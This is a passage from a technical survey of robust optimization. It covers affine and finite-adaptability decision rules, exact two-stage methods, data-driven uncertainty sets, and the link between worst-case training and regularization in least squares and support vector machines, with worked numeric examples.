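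The two parts together cost at most (2β + 1)·OPT. With n = 100 and natural logarithms, this bound is about 25 times the optimum, so the theorem is more informative about how the loss grows than about its size. The proof is also useful in practice, because a rule of this form has far fewer unknowns than a general affine rule. With 200 demands and 200 variables, computing the best affine rule took more than an hour on average, while the simpler rule took less than two minutes and its cost was at most 15 percent higher.

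The requirement that B has no negative entries is essential. El Housni and Goyal describe a family of problems with entries of −1, 0 and 1 in which the ratio has no upper limit, even for a single budgeted set. Negative entries arise whenever goods leave one place to serve another, as in production planning and facility location.

### Why experiments look so much better

In experiments, affine rules usually perform much better than these bounds. Delage and Iancu cite a study of supply contracts in which affine rules were suboptimal in only 2 of 300 cases. In *Beyond Worst-case* (El Housni and Goyal, 2018), the largest loss on randomly generated covering problems was 4 percent.

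The shape of the uncertainty set is part of the explanation. A simplex is a set with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle in the plane. Some affine rule matches the best rule at every corner of a simplex. With fixed recourse, an affine rule that satisfies the constraints at the corners satisfies them everywhere in the set, so affine rules are always optimal on a simplex. The affine rule was optimal for the two shops because their demands form a triangle.

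*Beyond Worst-case* shows that random covering problems are close to this ideal. El Housni and Goyal use duality to turn the problem into an equivalent one whose uncertainty set depends on B. If the entries of B are independent draws from one distribution between 0 and b with mean μ, the new set lies between a simplex and a slightly enlarged copy of it. For large problems, the ratio is then at most about b/μ with high probability. If the entries are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this bound is about 2 for any original uncertainty set.

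The result also casts some doubt on the experiments, because tests on problems with independent, identically distributed coefficients are weak evidence about problems with more structure. El Housni and Goyal constructed another random distribution, whose entries do not all follow the same law, under which affine rules lose a factor of order √m with high probability. The inventory tests are better evidence because their structure comes from a real type of problem, but the theorem by Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo covers much the same cases.

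### Rules with bends and curves

*Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* gives a small problem in which affine rules do no better than a fixed decision. The data (ζ₁, ζ₂) lie in a disc of radius 1, the adjustable decision y must be at least |ζ₁|, and the cost is y + |0.6ζ₁ + 0.8ζ₂|. The best rule is y = |ζ₁|, with a worst cost of 1.789. An affine rule must be at least 1 at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so its constant term is at least 1. Its values at the opposite points (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) average to that constant term, and the other part of the cost is 1 at each point. Its worst cost is therefore at least 2, which the fixed decision y = 1 achieves.

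A rule with a bend at zero does better. The modeller splits each deviation into a positive part ζ⁺ and a negative part ζ⁻ and looks for a rule that is affine in both parts. Since |ζ₁| = ζ₁⁺ + ζ₁⁻, this recovers the optimum of 1.789. The method needs a short description of the convex hull of the possible values of (ζ⁺, ζ⁻). For a budgeted set, Delage and Iancu give one: the two parts of each deviation are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, and all the parts together add up to at most Γ.

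Quadratic rules lead to a semidefinite program when the set is one ellipsoid, but they are generally intractable for a box. A neural network trained to turn data into decisions is even more flexible but harder to check. On a box with fixed recourse, a rule that sums separate functions of the individual deviations gives no better guarantee than an affine rule, because replacing each function with the straight line through its two end values leaves the guarantee intact.

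### Column-and-constraint generation

Some planners need the true adjustable optimum and have time for a long computation. Bo Zeng and Long Zhao published the standard exact method, column-and-constraint generation, in 2013. It builds on the linear program with a separate copy of the adjustable decisions for each corner of the uncertainty set, but adds corners only as needed.

Suppose only the demands h are uncertain and every demand can be met at some cost. The method keeps a short list of scenarios h¹, …, hˢ and alternates between two problems. The master problem is

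minimize cᵀx + t subject to t ≥ dᵀyʳ, Ax + Byʳ ≥ hʳ and yʳ ≥ 0 for r = 1, …, s.

The master problem considers only the scenarios listed so far, so its value is a lower bound on the true optimum. The subproblem takes the resulting x and finds the demand h that is most expensive to serve. The cost of x plus the cost of serving h is an upper bound, because x with the best response never costs more than this. If the bounds are equal, x is optimal. Otherwise, the method adds the new demand to the list, along with new constraints and a new vector of variables (the "columns" in the name). The cutting-plane method for static problems adds only constraints, because there the same decision must work for all data.

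For the two shops, the computation takes three rounds if the list starts with no extra demand.

| Scenarios in the list | Stock chosen | Lower bound | Worst demand | Worst total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 2.5 |
| and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |

In the third round the bounds meet, so the company should hold no stock. 

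The method always finishes, because the worst demand lies at a corner of the set and the method adds each corner at most once. The set can have an enormous number of corners, but the method often adds only a few. The subproblem is the bottleneck because it is the NP-hard search for the worst data. The usual approach replaces the cost of serving h with its dual, which turns the subproblem into a maximization with products of variables. An integer programming solver can then handle it.

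The argument about corners fails when decisions must be whole numbers. Suppose express deliveries come only in full units and the company holds no stock. At each corner of the triangle, one delivery is enough. But if each shop needs half a unit, the company must send two deliveries, so the worst demand lies between two corners. The dual of the cost is also unavailable, and exact methods need a second loop inside the subproblem.

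### Finite adaptability

Affine rules do not suit whole-number decisions, because an affine function that changes with the data takes fractional values between the whole ones. But waiting for the data often improves such decisions, even under constraint-wise uncertainty. For example, the single constraint ζ(2x − 1) ≥ 0, with ζ between −1 and 1, holds for every ζ if x is fixed at 1/2. If x must be 0 or 1, no fixed x satisfies the constraint for every ζ, but x = 1 works when ζ is positive and x = 0 works when ζ is negative.

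Bertsimas and Constantine Caramanis proposed finite adaptability, which allows the planner a small number K of responses. In the simplest version, the modeller divides the uncertainty set into K pieces and chooses one fixed response for each. Each piece then has an ordinary robust counterpart, and only the decisions x that come first link these counterparts. The responses can be whole numbers. In the opening example, two pieces are enough, with the response (1, 0) when a₁ is at least 1 and (0, 1) when it is at most 1.

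In the opening example, a fixed decision fails because one constraint is tightest at a₁ = 1/2 and the other at a₂ = 1/2. Any piece of the uncertainty set that contains both points has the same conflict as the whole set, so a useful division must separate them. Krzysztof Postek and Dick den Hertog turned this idea into an algorithm that repeatedly splits the set between the data values that cause the conflict.

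When deliveries to the two shops are divisible, splitting the triangle by which shop has the larger demand lowers the worst-case cost from 2 to 1.75. The company stocks half a unit at each shop and sends another half to the shop with the larger demand. Full flexibility would lower the worst-case cost to 1.5.

Grani Hanasusanto, Daniel Kuhn and Wolfram Wiesemann studied K-adaptability, which doesn't require dividing the uncertainty set in advance. The planner prepares K complete responses and picks the best one once the data are known, as a driver might plan three routes and choose one after hearing the traffic report. The optimization problem is to find x and K responses such that, for all possible data, at least one of the responses performs well. This is harder than solving K robust counterparts, because changing one response also changes the data for which the others are needed.

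A few responses can be enough when the data require only a few distinct actions, as in the opening example. They work less well when the right action varies in many directions at once. For two-stage problems with uncertain constraint coefficients, El Housni and Goyal showed that even letting the number of responses grow polynomially with the size of the problem does not, in general, significantly improve on a single fixed response.

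## Choosing the shape and size of the set from data, 2005 to 2026

An uncertainty set can protect a decision without containing the true data. In the purchasing problem, if each of the 100 items costs either 0.8 or 1.2, the ellipsoid with Ω = 3 contains none of the possible combinations of prices. Yet the reserve of 106 calculated from that ellipsoid is enough with a probability of at least 98.9 percent.

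A reserve of 106 covers every outcome in which the deviations add up to at most 30. These outcomes fill all the space on one side of a plane, and the ellipsoid is a small region on that side that just touches the plane. Only the rare outcomes beyond the plane cause a shortfall. In a problem with more choices, a different decision would have a different plane, with a different 1.1 percent of outcomes beyond it. The guarantee holds only if the planner fixes the decision before the errors occur and the errors are independent of the decision. An opponent who saw the decision first could make every item cost 1.2.

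### The cost of covering the data

Modellers sometimes overlook this and build a set that contains the true data with the required probability. The resulting decision is safe, but often much more cautious than they intended. Gorissen and colleagues consider ten independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1. A ball that contains the error vector half the time has a radius of 3.06, and a constraint protected over this ball holds about 99.9 percent of the time. (Their own figure for the risk, 7 × 10⁻²¹, comes from a missing square root.)

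The gap widens with the number of errors. If the 100 costs have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, a ball that contains the scaled errors 99 percent of the time has a radius of 11.65 and adds 23.3 to the reserve. A radius of 2.33 makes the reserve sufficient 99 percent of the time and adds only 4.7.

Coverage does have an advantage when there are many constraints. When the data fall in the set, all the robust constraints hold at once, so the modeller needn't divide the tolerance among them. Coverage is also the only option if the modeller knows only the ranges of the errors. In that case, no set smaller than the box gives any probability guarantee.

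### Sets from a risk measure

Dimitris Bertsimas and David Brown showed in 2009 how to derive a set from past observations and the decision maker's attitude to risk. They start from a coherent risk measure, a rule that assigns a number to an uncertain loss and meets four conditions:

- a loss that is higher in every case has at least as high a risk;
- adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk;
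- doubling the loss doubles the risk;
- the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

By a standard theorem, every such measure equals the highest expected loss over some family of probability distributions. If the possible data are N past observations a¹, …, aᴺ, a distribution is a list of weights q₁, …, q_N, and the expected value of aᵀx is

(q₁a¹ + … + q_Naᴺ)ᵀx.

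Requiring the risk of aᵀx to be at most b is therefore the same as requiring the constraint to hold for every weighted average that the family allows.

Suppose the prices of two goods in four past months were (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4), and a buyer needs one unit of each. The buyer measures risk by the average cost in the worst half of cases, an example of conditional value-at-risk. The corners of the uncertainty set are then averages of two observations, and the highest total price in the set is 5, the average of the two highest monthly totals, 6 and 4. A box around the observed prices would give 3 + 4 = 7, although the two goods never reached their highest prices together. The highest total would be 6 if the buyer considered only the worst month, and 4.5 if the buyer considered only the average.

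This method needs no assumption about how the prices are related, because the relationship is already in the observations. It does assume that the future resembles the past, and the basic version treats the observations as the full range of possibilities, which is risky when there are few of them. With 50 monthly observations of 200 shares, an investor who can sell shares short can find portfolios with the same return in every observed month. These portfolios have no risk under this set, and the optimization will favor them.

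### Sets from hypothesis tests

A modeller can use a statistical test to account for limited data. The test rejects a probability distribution if the observations would be too unlikely under it. The modeller keeps every distribution that the test does not reject and protects the decision against the worst of them.

Gorissen and colleagues describe a version for data with L possible values, where the uncertain quantities are the probabilities p₁, …, p_L. If value i made up a share p̂ᵢ of N past observations, one such set contains all probabilities with

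N Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / p̂ᵢ ≤ χ²,

where χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom. For large N, this set contains the true probabilities about 95 percent of the time. Suppose that half of 100 past purchases cost 0.8 and half cost 1.2. The probability of the higher price then lies between 40.2 and 59.8 percent, so the expected cost of 100 items is at most 103.9. With 10,000 past purchases, the limit falls to 100.4.

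These figures protect the planner against a wrong estimate of the average, but not against the variation of the actual total around it. Bertsimas, Vishal Gupta and Nathan Kallus therefore bounded a high percentile of aᵀx over all the distributions that pass the test, and chose the uncertainty set whose protection level equals that bound. They guarantee with, say, 95 percent confidence over the draw of the sample that every robust decision satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε. Some of the tests do not require the coefficients to be independent. In their experiments on portfolios and queues, these sets clearly outperformed traditional ones.

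Chaithanya Bandi and Bertsimas used the central limit theorem to build a simpler set, which limits only the sum of the errors. For n independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the sum must lie within ρσ√n of zero. In the purchasing problem with two possible prices, ρ = 3 again gives a reserve of 106. But if one item's error counts more than another's, raising the first error and lowering the second by the same amount increases the cost without changing the sum. Because that amount can be any size, the worst-case cost has no limit. Gorissen and colleagues advise preventing this by also keeping each error within its own interval.

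### Sampled constraints

A modeller who can simulate the data may not need to describe a set. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed drawing N random data values and requiring the constraint to hold for each one. They assume that the constraint is convex in the decision for every data value, and that the samples are drawn independently from the data's true distribution. The modeller need not know this distribution, since past observations can serve as the samples.

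The proof imagines one extra sample. Draw N + 1 samples, set one aside at random, and find the best decision for the others. This decision can violate the constraint for the missing sample only if including that sample would have changed the optimum. In a convex problem with n decision variables, at most n constraints can have this effect, much as two lines are enough to fix a corner in the plane. The average probability of a violation is therefore at most n/(N + 1). By Markov's inequality, the probability of a violation exceeds ε with a chance of at most β if

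N ≥ n/(εβ) − 1.

For two variables and ε = β = 0.01, this means 2/0.0001 − 1 = 19,999 samples. Calafiore and Campi tested this case on a small linear program with four uncertain constraints, each with its coefficients in a ball of radius 0.2. The exact robust optimum was −1.5590. The sampled program gave a slightly better value, −1.5594, because it protects against fewer cases.

The formula requires more samples than necessary. In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti published a sharper one that requires only 662 for the same guarantee. In the purchasing problem, where the reserve is the only variable, 459 samples are enough. The reserve is then the highest of 459 simulated totals, typically about 106.

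The number of samples does not depend on how many data are uncertain, whereas the size of a regular grid grows exponentially with that number. Sampling also works when the data enter the constraint in a way that has no known exact robust counterpart, as when the positions of the points in a polynomial fit are uncertain.

Sampling suits chance constraints better than hard ones. With two uncertain coefficients per constraint, thousands of samples come close to every part of the ball, so the two optima above nearly agree. With 100 uncertain costs, the samples almost never come near the worst case of 120. In an extreme example from Calafiore and Campi, x must be at least one million with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise only nonnegative. The robust minimum of x is one million, but 19,999 samples give zero about 98 percent of the time. Whether zero is acceptable depends on the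 consequences of violating the constraint in the rare case.

### Conformal and learned sets

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns any forecast into a set with guaranteed coverage. The modeller measures how far each past data vector was from its forecast and sorts these distances. For 99 past vectors and a coverage of 95 percent, the 95th smallest distance becomes the radius of the set around the next forecast. The method assumes only that the past vectors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The guarantee holds even for a bad forecast, but the set is then large. In 2021, Chancellor Johnstone and Bruce Cox used this method to build ellipsoidal sets for robust optimization and compared them with traditional ellipsoids in simulations.

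These sets can be far too cautious because their guarantee is about coverage. When every item costs 0.8 or 1.2, all past vectors of scaled deviations have length 10, so a conformal ball around the nominal costs has a radius of 10. The reserve is then 120, the same as for the box. A planner who applied the method to the total cost instead of the vector of 100 costs would set aside the 95th smallest of 99 past totals, or about 103.

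This shortcut is valid because the planner buys the same 100 items whatever the data show. If the solver also chooses which items to buy, it will favour those that happened to be cheap in the records, so the totals for those items will be too optimistic. The usual solution is to choose the items using one part of the data and set the reserve using the rest.

In 2023, Irina Wang and colleagues proposed learning the set from the performance of the final decision. Their method solves the robust problem for a trial set, measures the cost and constraint violations of the resulting decision on data, and adjusts the set's shape and size to lower the cost while keeping violations within a limit. In their experiments, the learned sets outperformed conventional ones on new data. A learned set does not have to resemble the data, which is consistent with the fact that a guarantee does not require coverage.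 However, the method must solve many robust problems, and a modeller who tunes and tests the set on the same data will underestimate the risk.

### Dependent data

For errors that depend on one another, Goldberg, Poss and Shtern (2025), in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets*, propose a set that an expert can describe without estimating correlations. Each uncertain value δᵢ stays within γᵢᵢ of its nominal value, and for selected pairs

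|δᵢ − δⱼ| ≤ γᵢⱼ.

The section on solvable counterparts used a set of this kind for the trader's crude oil and diesel prices. Such sets also suit wind power at nearby sites, delays on adjoining roads, and oxygen levels in neighbouring parts of a tumour, which affect how well radiation works.

If the modeller knows the correlations, they can use a probability to set the limits. Goldberg and colleagues set each limit to a multiple of the standard deviation of δᵢ or of the difference δᵢ − δⱼ. When only means and covariances are known, covering n values with probability 1 − p takes a multiple of √(n/p), while protecting a single constraint takes √(1/p − 1). For five values and p = 1 percent, these multiples are 22.4 and 9.9. Protecting m constraints together takes √(m/p − 1), which is smaller than √(n/p) if m is at most n.

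For normally distributed data with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring values, the new set had 1.7 times the volume of the ellipsoid, and the box had 47 times the volume of the ellipsoid. With a correlation of 0.2, the ratios were 1.6 and 6.6. Each set covered five values with a probability of at least 99 percent.

They also tested the sets on retailers who order stock in advance and can ship it to one another once they know the demand. In simulations with 10,000 demand vectors per problem, the box gave the lowest average cost but a much higher maximum cost than the ellipsoid. The new set gave a maximum cost close to the ellipsoid's and a somewhat lower average cost, and took much less time to compute.

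A limit on differences helps mainly when the errors can offset each other. Goldberg and colleagues prove that when all the uncertain coefficients in a constraint multiply quantities of the same sign, the worst case puts every coefficient at its upper limit or every coefficient at its lower limit. The set can then improve on the box only if a narrow range for one value shortens the ranges of its neighbours. In the purchasing problem all the ranges are equal, so the set would require the same reserve as the box, 120. Because of the same property, finding the best route with uncertain travel times remains an ordinary shortest-path problem.

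### Positive data

Boxes and ellipsoids can also include impossible values. Suppose a plan needs a total of b units of energy from solar panels whose output per square metre is uncertain. A large enough ellipsoid around the expected outputs contains negative ones, and no number of panels can then meet the requirement. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, avoid this by measuring deviations with the function

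g(z) = z − ln z − 1,

where z is the ratio of a value to its nominal value. The function is zero at z = 1 and grows without limit as z approaches zero or infinity. With one uncertain value and a limit of g(z) ≤ 1, the value can be anywhere between 16 and 315 percent of its nominal value. Raising the limit to 3 lowers the bottom of the range to about 2 percent, but no limit lowers it to zero. For several values, the modeller sets a limit τ on a norm of the deviations. The function is convex, so Fenchel duality gives a counterpart that a convex solver can handle.

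Tanaka and colleagues also prove a probability guarantee for independent lognormal data, whose logarithms are normal. The proof requires the set to contain the data with the guaranteed probability, which makes the set very large. For 24 hourly values whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.2, a 95 percent guarantee needs a set that includes a case where one value falls to about 2 percent of its median. The probability that such a value falls below even 39 percent of its median is only about one in a million. A modeller would do better to choose τ by one of the other methods they suggest, which are to include all past observations, set a floor for the worst value, or set a minimum for the guaranteed objective value.

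### Is the size arbitrary?

Critics of robust optimization object that its guarantees are only as meaningful as the modeller's choice of set size. Sometimes the source of the error determines the size. *Robust Optimization Methods for Chance Constrained, Simulation-Based, and Bilevel Problems* (Yanıkoğlu, 2014) gives the example of a measurement of 9.5, rounded to the nearest tenth, whose true value must lie between 9.45 and 9.55. Errors in forecasts of demand or prices usually have no such limits.

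A modeller can plot the optimal cost for a range of set sizes, much as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski suggested for Ω, to see where extra protection becomes expensive. The modeller still needs a probability bound or a simulation to judge how likely the constraint is to fail, because the curve does not show this.

Simulating a finished decision takes little computation because it involves no optimization. About 26,500 random data values are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point with 99 percent confidence, according to a formula in Calafiore and Campi. If the estimated risk is lower than necessary, the modeller can shrink the set and solve again, as Nemirovski did with the 200 assets. The final test should use fresh data.

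Gorissen and colleagues recommend simulating the original model, including any adjustments the decision maker would make in practice, and checking whether the results change under other distributions. They also warn against using the price of robustness when the objective itself is uncertain, because it compares the nominal decision's cost when there are no errors with the robust decision's cost in its worst case. A fairer comparison uses the average costs of both decisions on the same simulated data.

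They apply this advice to a retailer who commits to monthly orders for a year and pays a penalty for departing from them. Demand could differ from its forecast by up to 50 percent. The table shows average costs over 500 simulated years for two data sets, A12 and W12, with standard deviations in brackets. "Re-solved" means the retailer updated the plan every month.

| Plan | A12 | W12 |
|---|---|---|
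| Nominal | 999 (217) | 16,002 (3,634) |
| Robust, fixed decisions | 1,080 (81) | 21,564 (1,415) |
| Robust, affine rules | 1,030 (105) | 18,577 (179) |
| Nominal, re-solved | 967 (156) | 16,276 (1,447) |
| Robust, fixed decisions, re-solved | 1,030 (47) | 17,578 (309) |
| Robust, affine rules, re-solved | 1,063 (65) | 18,577 (178) |
| Perfect foresight | 826 (95) | 12,950 (1,024) |

The nominal plans have the lowest average costs, but the costs of the robust plans mostly vary much less. For W12, a cost two standard deviations above the average is about 23,300 with the nominal plan and 18,900 with affine rules. A retailer who could survive a bad year would reasonably choose the nominal plan. The simulation also favors the nominal plan, because monthly demands were independent and evenly spread over their ranges, so high and low months tended to cancel out.

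### Graded violations

The size of the set is a concern partly because the basic robust counterpart guarantees nothing for data outside it. Globalized robust optimization, which Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds a guarantee for such data. The constraint must hold for all data in a normal range, and outside that range the violation may be at most α times the distance from the range.

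Suppose the normal range in the purchasing problem is the ellipsoid with Ω = 3, and costs outside it must still lie in the box. If all 100 items cost 1.2, the vector of scaled deviations has length 10 and lies 7 beyond the ellipsoid, so the shortfall may be at most 7α. This case determines the reserve, which is 120 − 7α for any α between 0 and 2. The reserve is 120 at α = 0, which gives full protection, 113 at α = 1, and 106 at α = 2, the same as for the ellipsoid alone. The planner now has to choose both the normal range and α, but α has a practical meaning as the rate at which the shortfall may grow with distance from the normal range.

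Light robustness, from Fischetti and Monaci, instead limits how much worse the objective may be than the nominal optimum, then minimizes a weighted sum of the constraint violations. In *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Roos and den Hertog (2018) point out that both methods still treat each constraint separately. They propose a single limit on the expected total violation, which must hold for every distribution with a given range, mean and mean absolute deviation.

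When the uncertain data are right-hand sides, such as demands, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the lowest value, the mean and the highest value. Suppose demand lies between 80 and 120, with a mean of 100 and a mean absolute deviation of 10. In the worst distribution, demand is 120 with probability 1/4. A supply of x, with x at least 100, then leaves an expected shortage of (120 − x)/4. If the expected shortage may be at most 2 units, the supplier needs 112 units instead of the 120 that a hard constraint requires. With several customers, the solver can place the permitted shortage where it saves the most money, so the modeller has to scale the constraints to make one unit of violation equally serious in each.

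Roos and den Hertog tested the method on NETLIB problems with errors of 1 percent. On some, the standard robust solution raised the objective value by more than 4 percent, while their method raised it by 0.1 percent and prevented over half of the violation. The method also gives an answer when the robust counterpart has no solution, as happened with four problems in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's study. But a limit on the expected violation allows an occasional large one, so the method does not suit constraints such as the material balance in a chemical plant.

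### A target instead of a size

In robust satisficing, which Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed in the early 2020s, the decision maker chooses an acceptable cost T, somewhat above the nominal optimum, instead of the size of a set. The method then finds the decision with the smallest number k such that, for all possible data, the cost exceeds T by at most k times the distance between the data and their nominal values.

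Suppose a firm can ship its goods by truck for 100 + 8z, by rail for 106 + 2z, or by a mix of the two, where z is the unexpected rise in the fuel price. To meet a target of 103 when z = 0, it must send at least half by truck. Sending exactly half gives a cost of 103 + 5z, so k = 5. Sending more by truck would make the cost more sensitive to the fuel price.

Under ordinary robust optimization, a firm that protects itself against rises of up to r sends everything by truck when r is below 1 and everything by rail when r is above 1. A small change in r near 1 can therefore reverse the whole plan, even though nobody knows r well, while a small change in the target only shifts the split. The firm must still choose the target and, when several data are uncertain, a way to measure distance. But managers usually have a budget in mind that can serve as the target, and very few have an opinion about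 what Ω should be.

### Models that only look equivalent

A carefully chosen set can still give poor results if the modeller has written the constraints in the wrong form. Two models that are equivalent for exact data may have different robust counterparts. Gorissen and colleagues give the example

|x₁ − ζ| + |x₂ − ζ| ≤ 2 for every ζ between −1 and 1.

Any pair with x₂ = −x₁ and x₁ between −1 and 1 satisfies the constraint. To remove the absolute values, modellers often introduce variables y₁ and y₂, each at least as large as one of the two terms, and limit their sum to 2. If y₁ and y₂ are fixed before ζ is known, each must cover its own worst case. That may be ζ = 1 for one and ζ = −1 for the other, which leaves x₁ = x₂ = 0 as the only solution. Writing the constraint once for each of the four combinations of signs gives the correct robust counterpart. The general rule is to keep uncertain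 data from one constraint together in that constraint.

The order of words such as "every" and "at least one" matters for similar reasons. Suppose two ferries serve an island, and a storm may stop either ferry but never both. At least one ferry runs in every storm, but it isn't always the same one. The standard way to model "at least one of these constraints must hold" is to pick one constraint in advance and require it to hold for all data. In this example, that method would wrongly imply that the island can be cut off.

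A fixed decision can rarely satisfy an equation with uncertain coefficients, so the modeller needs to rewrite the equation. Sometimes an inequality can replace it. In a transport problem, for example, the modeller can require deliveries to be at least equal to demand, and the cheapest plan will not deliver more than necessary. Otherwise, the modeller can use the equation to eliminate a variable whose value can be determined after the data are known, such as the stock level in a warehouse.

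It matters which variable the modeller eliminates. Take the constraints

ζ₁x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ + ζ₂x₃ ≤ 5,

where all three variables may depend on ζ₁. Eliminating x₂ turns the inequality into (1 − ζ₁)x₁ + (ζ₂ − 1)x₃ ≤ 4, which is still linear in the data. Eliminating x₁ would introduce the fraction 1/ζ₁, and eliminating x₃ the product ζ₁ζ₂, both of which are much harder to handle.

A model with a better guaranteed value can still lead to a worse decision. Gorissen and colleagues describe a warehouse that orders stock in two periods and replans the second order after seeing the first period's demand. The best first order was about 2.3 units, with a worst-case cost of 10.8. A robust model with fixed decisions gave a first order of 4.4 units, with a worst-case cost of 14.9. The more flexible model with affine rules gave 5.3 units, with a worst-case cost of 16.8. Both models overstated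 the true cost because they used auxiliary variables for the cost of each period, and the flexible model reached a lower value of that overstated cost.

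## Worst-case training of linear models, 2009 to 2019

Training a statistical model is also an optimization problem with uncertain data. The decision is the set of weights, chosen to minimize error on training examples, and the data are the examples, which may contain measurement errors. Analysts usually add a penalty on the size of the weights, called regularization, to keep the weights from reacting too strongly to these errors. For several standard linear models, this penalty is exactly the protection level of a robust counterpart.

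### Robust least squares

Let each row of a matrix X hold the features of one example, y the values to predict, and w the weights. Least squares minimizes the residual ‖Xw − y‖. In 1997, El Ghaoui and Lebret allowed for errors ΔX and Δy in X and y, and minimized the largest residual these errors could cause. In the basic version, the squares of all the errors add up to at most ρ².

To find this worst case, write r for Xw − y, E for the matrix [ΔX Δy] and v for the vector (w, −1). With errors, the residual vector is r + Ev. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to each row of E, gives ‖Ev‖ ≤ ρ‖v‖, so

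‖r + Ev‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ρ‖v‖ = ‖Xw − y‖ + ρ√(‖w‖² + 1).

The matrix E = ρrvᵀ/(‖r‖‖v‖) belongs to the uncertainty set and adds to r a vector of length ρ‖v‖ in the direction of r, so it reaches the bound. If r is zero, any unit vector can replace r/‖r‖. The right side is therefore the exact worst-case residual, and minimizing it is a second-order cone program.

Suppose two features are nearly identical. One example has features (1, 1) and target 2, and the other has features (1, 1.01) and target 3. The weights (−98, 100) fit both examples exactly, through the same kind of cancellation that ruined the nominal antenna designs. With ρ = 0.01, their worst-case residual is 1.40. The weights (1.25, 1.25) have a residual of 0.70 on the recorded data and a worst-case residual of only 0.72.

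Setting the gradient of the worst-case residual to zero gives, when r is not zero,

(XᵀX + μI)w = Xᵀy, with μ = ρ‖r‖/√(‖w‖² + 1).

This is the equation for Tikhonov regularization, also called ridge regression, which minimizes ‖Xw − y‖² + μ‖w‖². Analysts usually choose μ by trial and error, but here the error bound ρ determines it. El Ghaoui and Lebret's algorithm takes about as much work as one singular value decomposition of X, a standard matrix computation.

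Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (1997). They contrasted it with total least squares, an older technique that also allows for errors in X but sets no explicit limit on their size. Total least squares looks for small corrections to the data that improve the fit, while the robust method assumes the errors that make the fit worst.

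### The worst-case hinge loss

A linear classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of wᵀx + b, where b is a constant. The margin of an example with input x and label y is y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero for margins of at least 1 and rises by one unit for each unit the margin falls below 1. A support vector machine minimizes the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty on w.

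Suppose the input may contain an error δ whose length, in some norm, is at most ρ. The error changes the margin by y·wᵀδ, which can be as low as −ρ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. A lower margin never reduces the hinge loss, so the error that minimizes the margin also maximizes the loss. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − y(wᵀx + b) + ρ‖w‖\*).

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0 gives the input (1, 0.5, 1), labelled +1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the loss without errors is zero. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.4, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3.5, and the margin can fall by 1.4 to 0.6. The worst-case loss is 0.4, at the input (0.6, 0.9, 0.6). If instead the error has a Euclidean length of at most 0.4, the dual norm is √5.25 ≈ 2.29, so the margin can fall only to 1.08 and the worst-case loss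 is zero.

Both sets have a radius of 0.4, but the cube of coordinate-wise errors contains the Euclidean ball and extends well beyond it at the corners. The smallest Euclidean ball that contains the cube has a radius of 0.69 and would give a loss of 0.59. Coordinate-wise errors must exceed 0.57 to change the predicted label, and Euclidean errors must exceed 0.87.

If every example has its own error set, the robust training problem is to minimize ξ₁ + … + ξₘ subject to

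ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) + ρ‖w‖\* and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

This is a linear program for coordinate-wise errors and a second-order cone program for Euclidean ones.

### Support vector machines and a shared budget

The penalty of a standard support vector machine comes from a different set, in which the examples share one budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, let the errors δ₁, …, δₘ have a total length of at most c. They assumed that no linear classifier labels every training example correctly. For every w and b, the largest possible sum of hinge losses is then exactly

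c‖w‖\* + the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)) over all examples.

An error δᵢ raises the loss of example i by at most ‖w‖\* times the length of δᵢ, so all the errors together raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖\*. This bound is reached because any classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example's margin is below 1, so its loss rises by one unit for each unit its margin falls. Applying the whole budget c to that example can therefore add exactly c‖w‖\*.

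This worst case changes only one example, so the theorem holds for many other sets. For example, a set that lets any one example move by up to c, and leaves the rest unchanged, gives the same counterpart. The usual support vector machine penalizes the squared norm, but Xu and colleagues note that this is equivalent after a change in the coefficient. Bertsimas and Fertis found the result for linear classifiers independently in 2008.

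When each example has its own budget, all the examples can reach their worst cases at once. The table shows four examples with the weights used above, for which an error of 0.4 in each coordinate can lower a margin by 1.4.

| Margin | Loss without errors | Shared budget of 0.4, spent on the last example | Separate budgets of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
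| −1 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The shared budget adds 1.4, which equals c‖w‖\*. Separate budgets add 3.2. Two examples contribute the full 1.4, one contributes 0.4, and the example with a margin of 3 contributes nothing because its margin stays above 1 even in the worst case. Other weights would change these contributions, so the loss added by separate budgets is not a fixed multiple of ‖w‖\*. Dividing the budget equally into separate budgets of 0.1 adds 0.7 instead of 1.4, because only the last two examples contribute.

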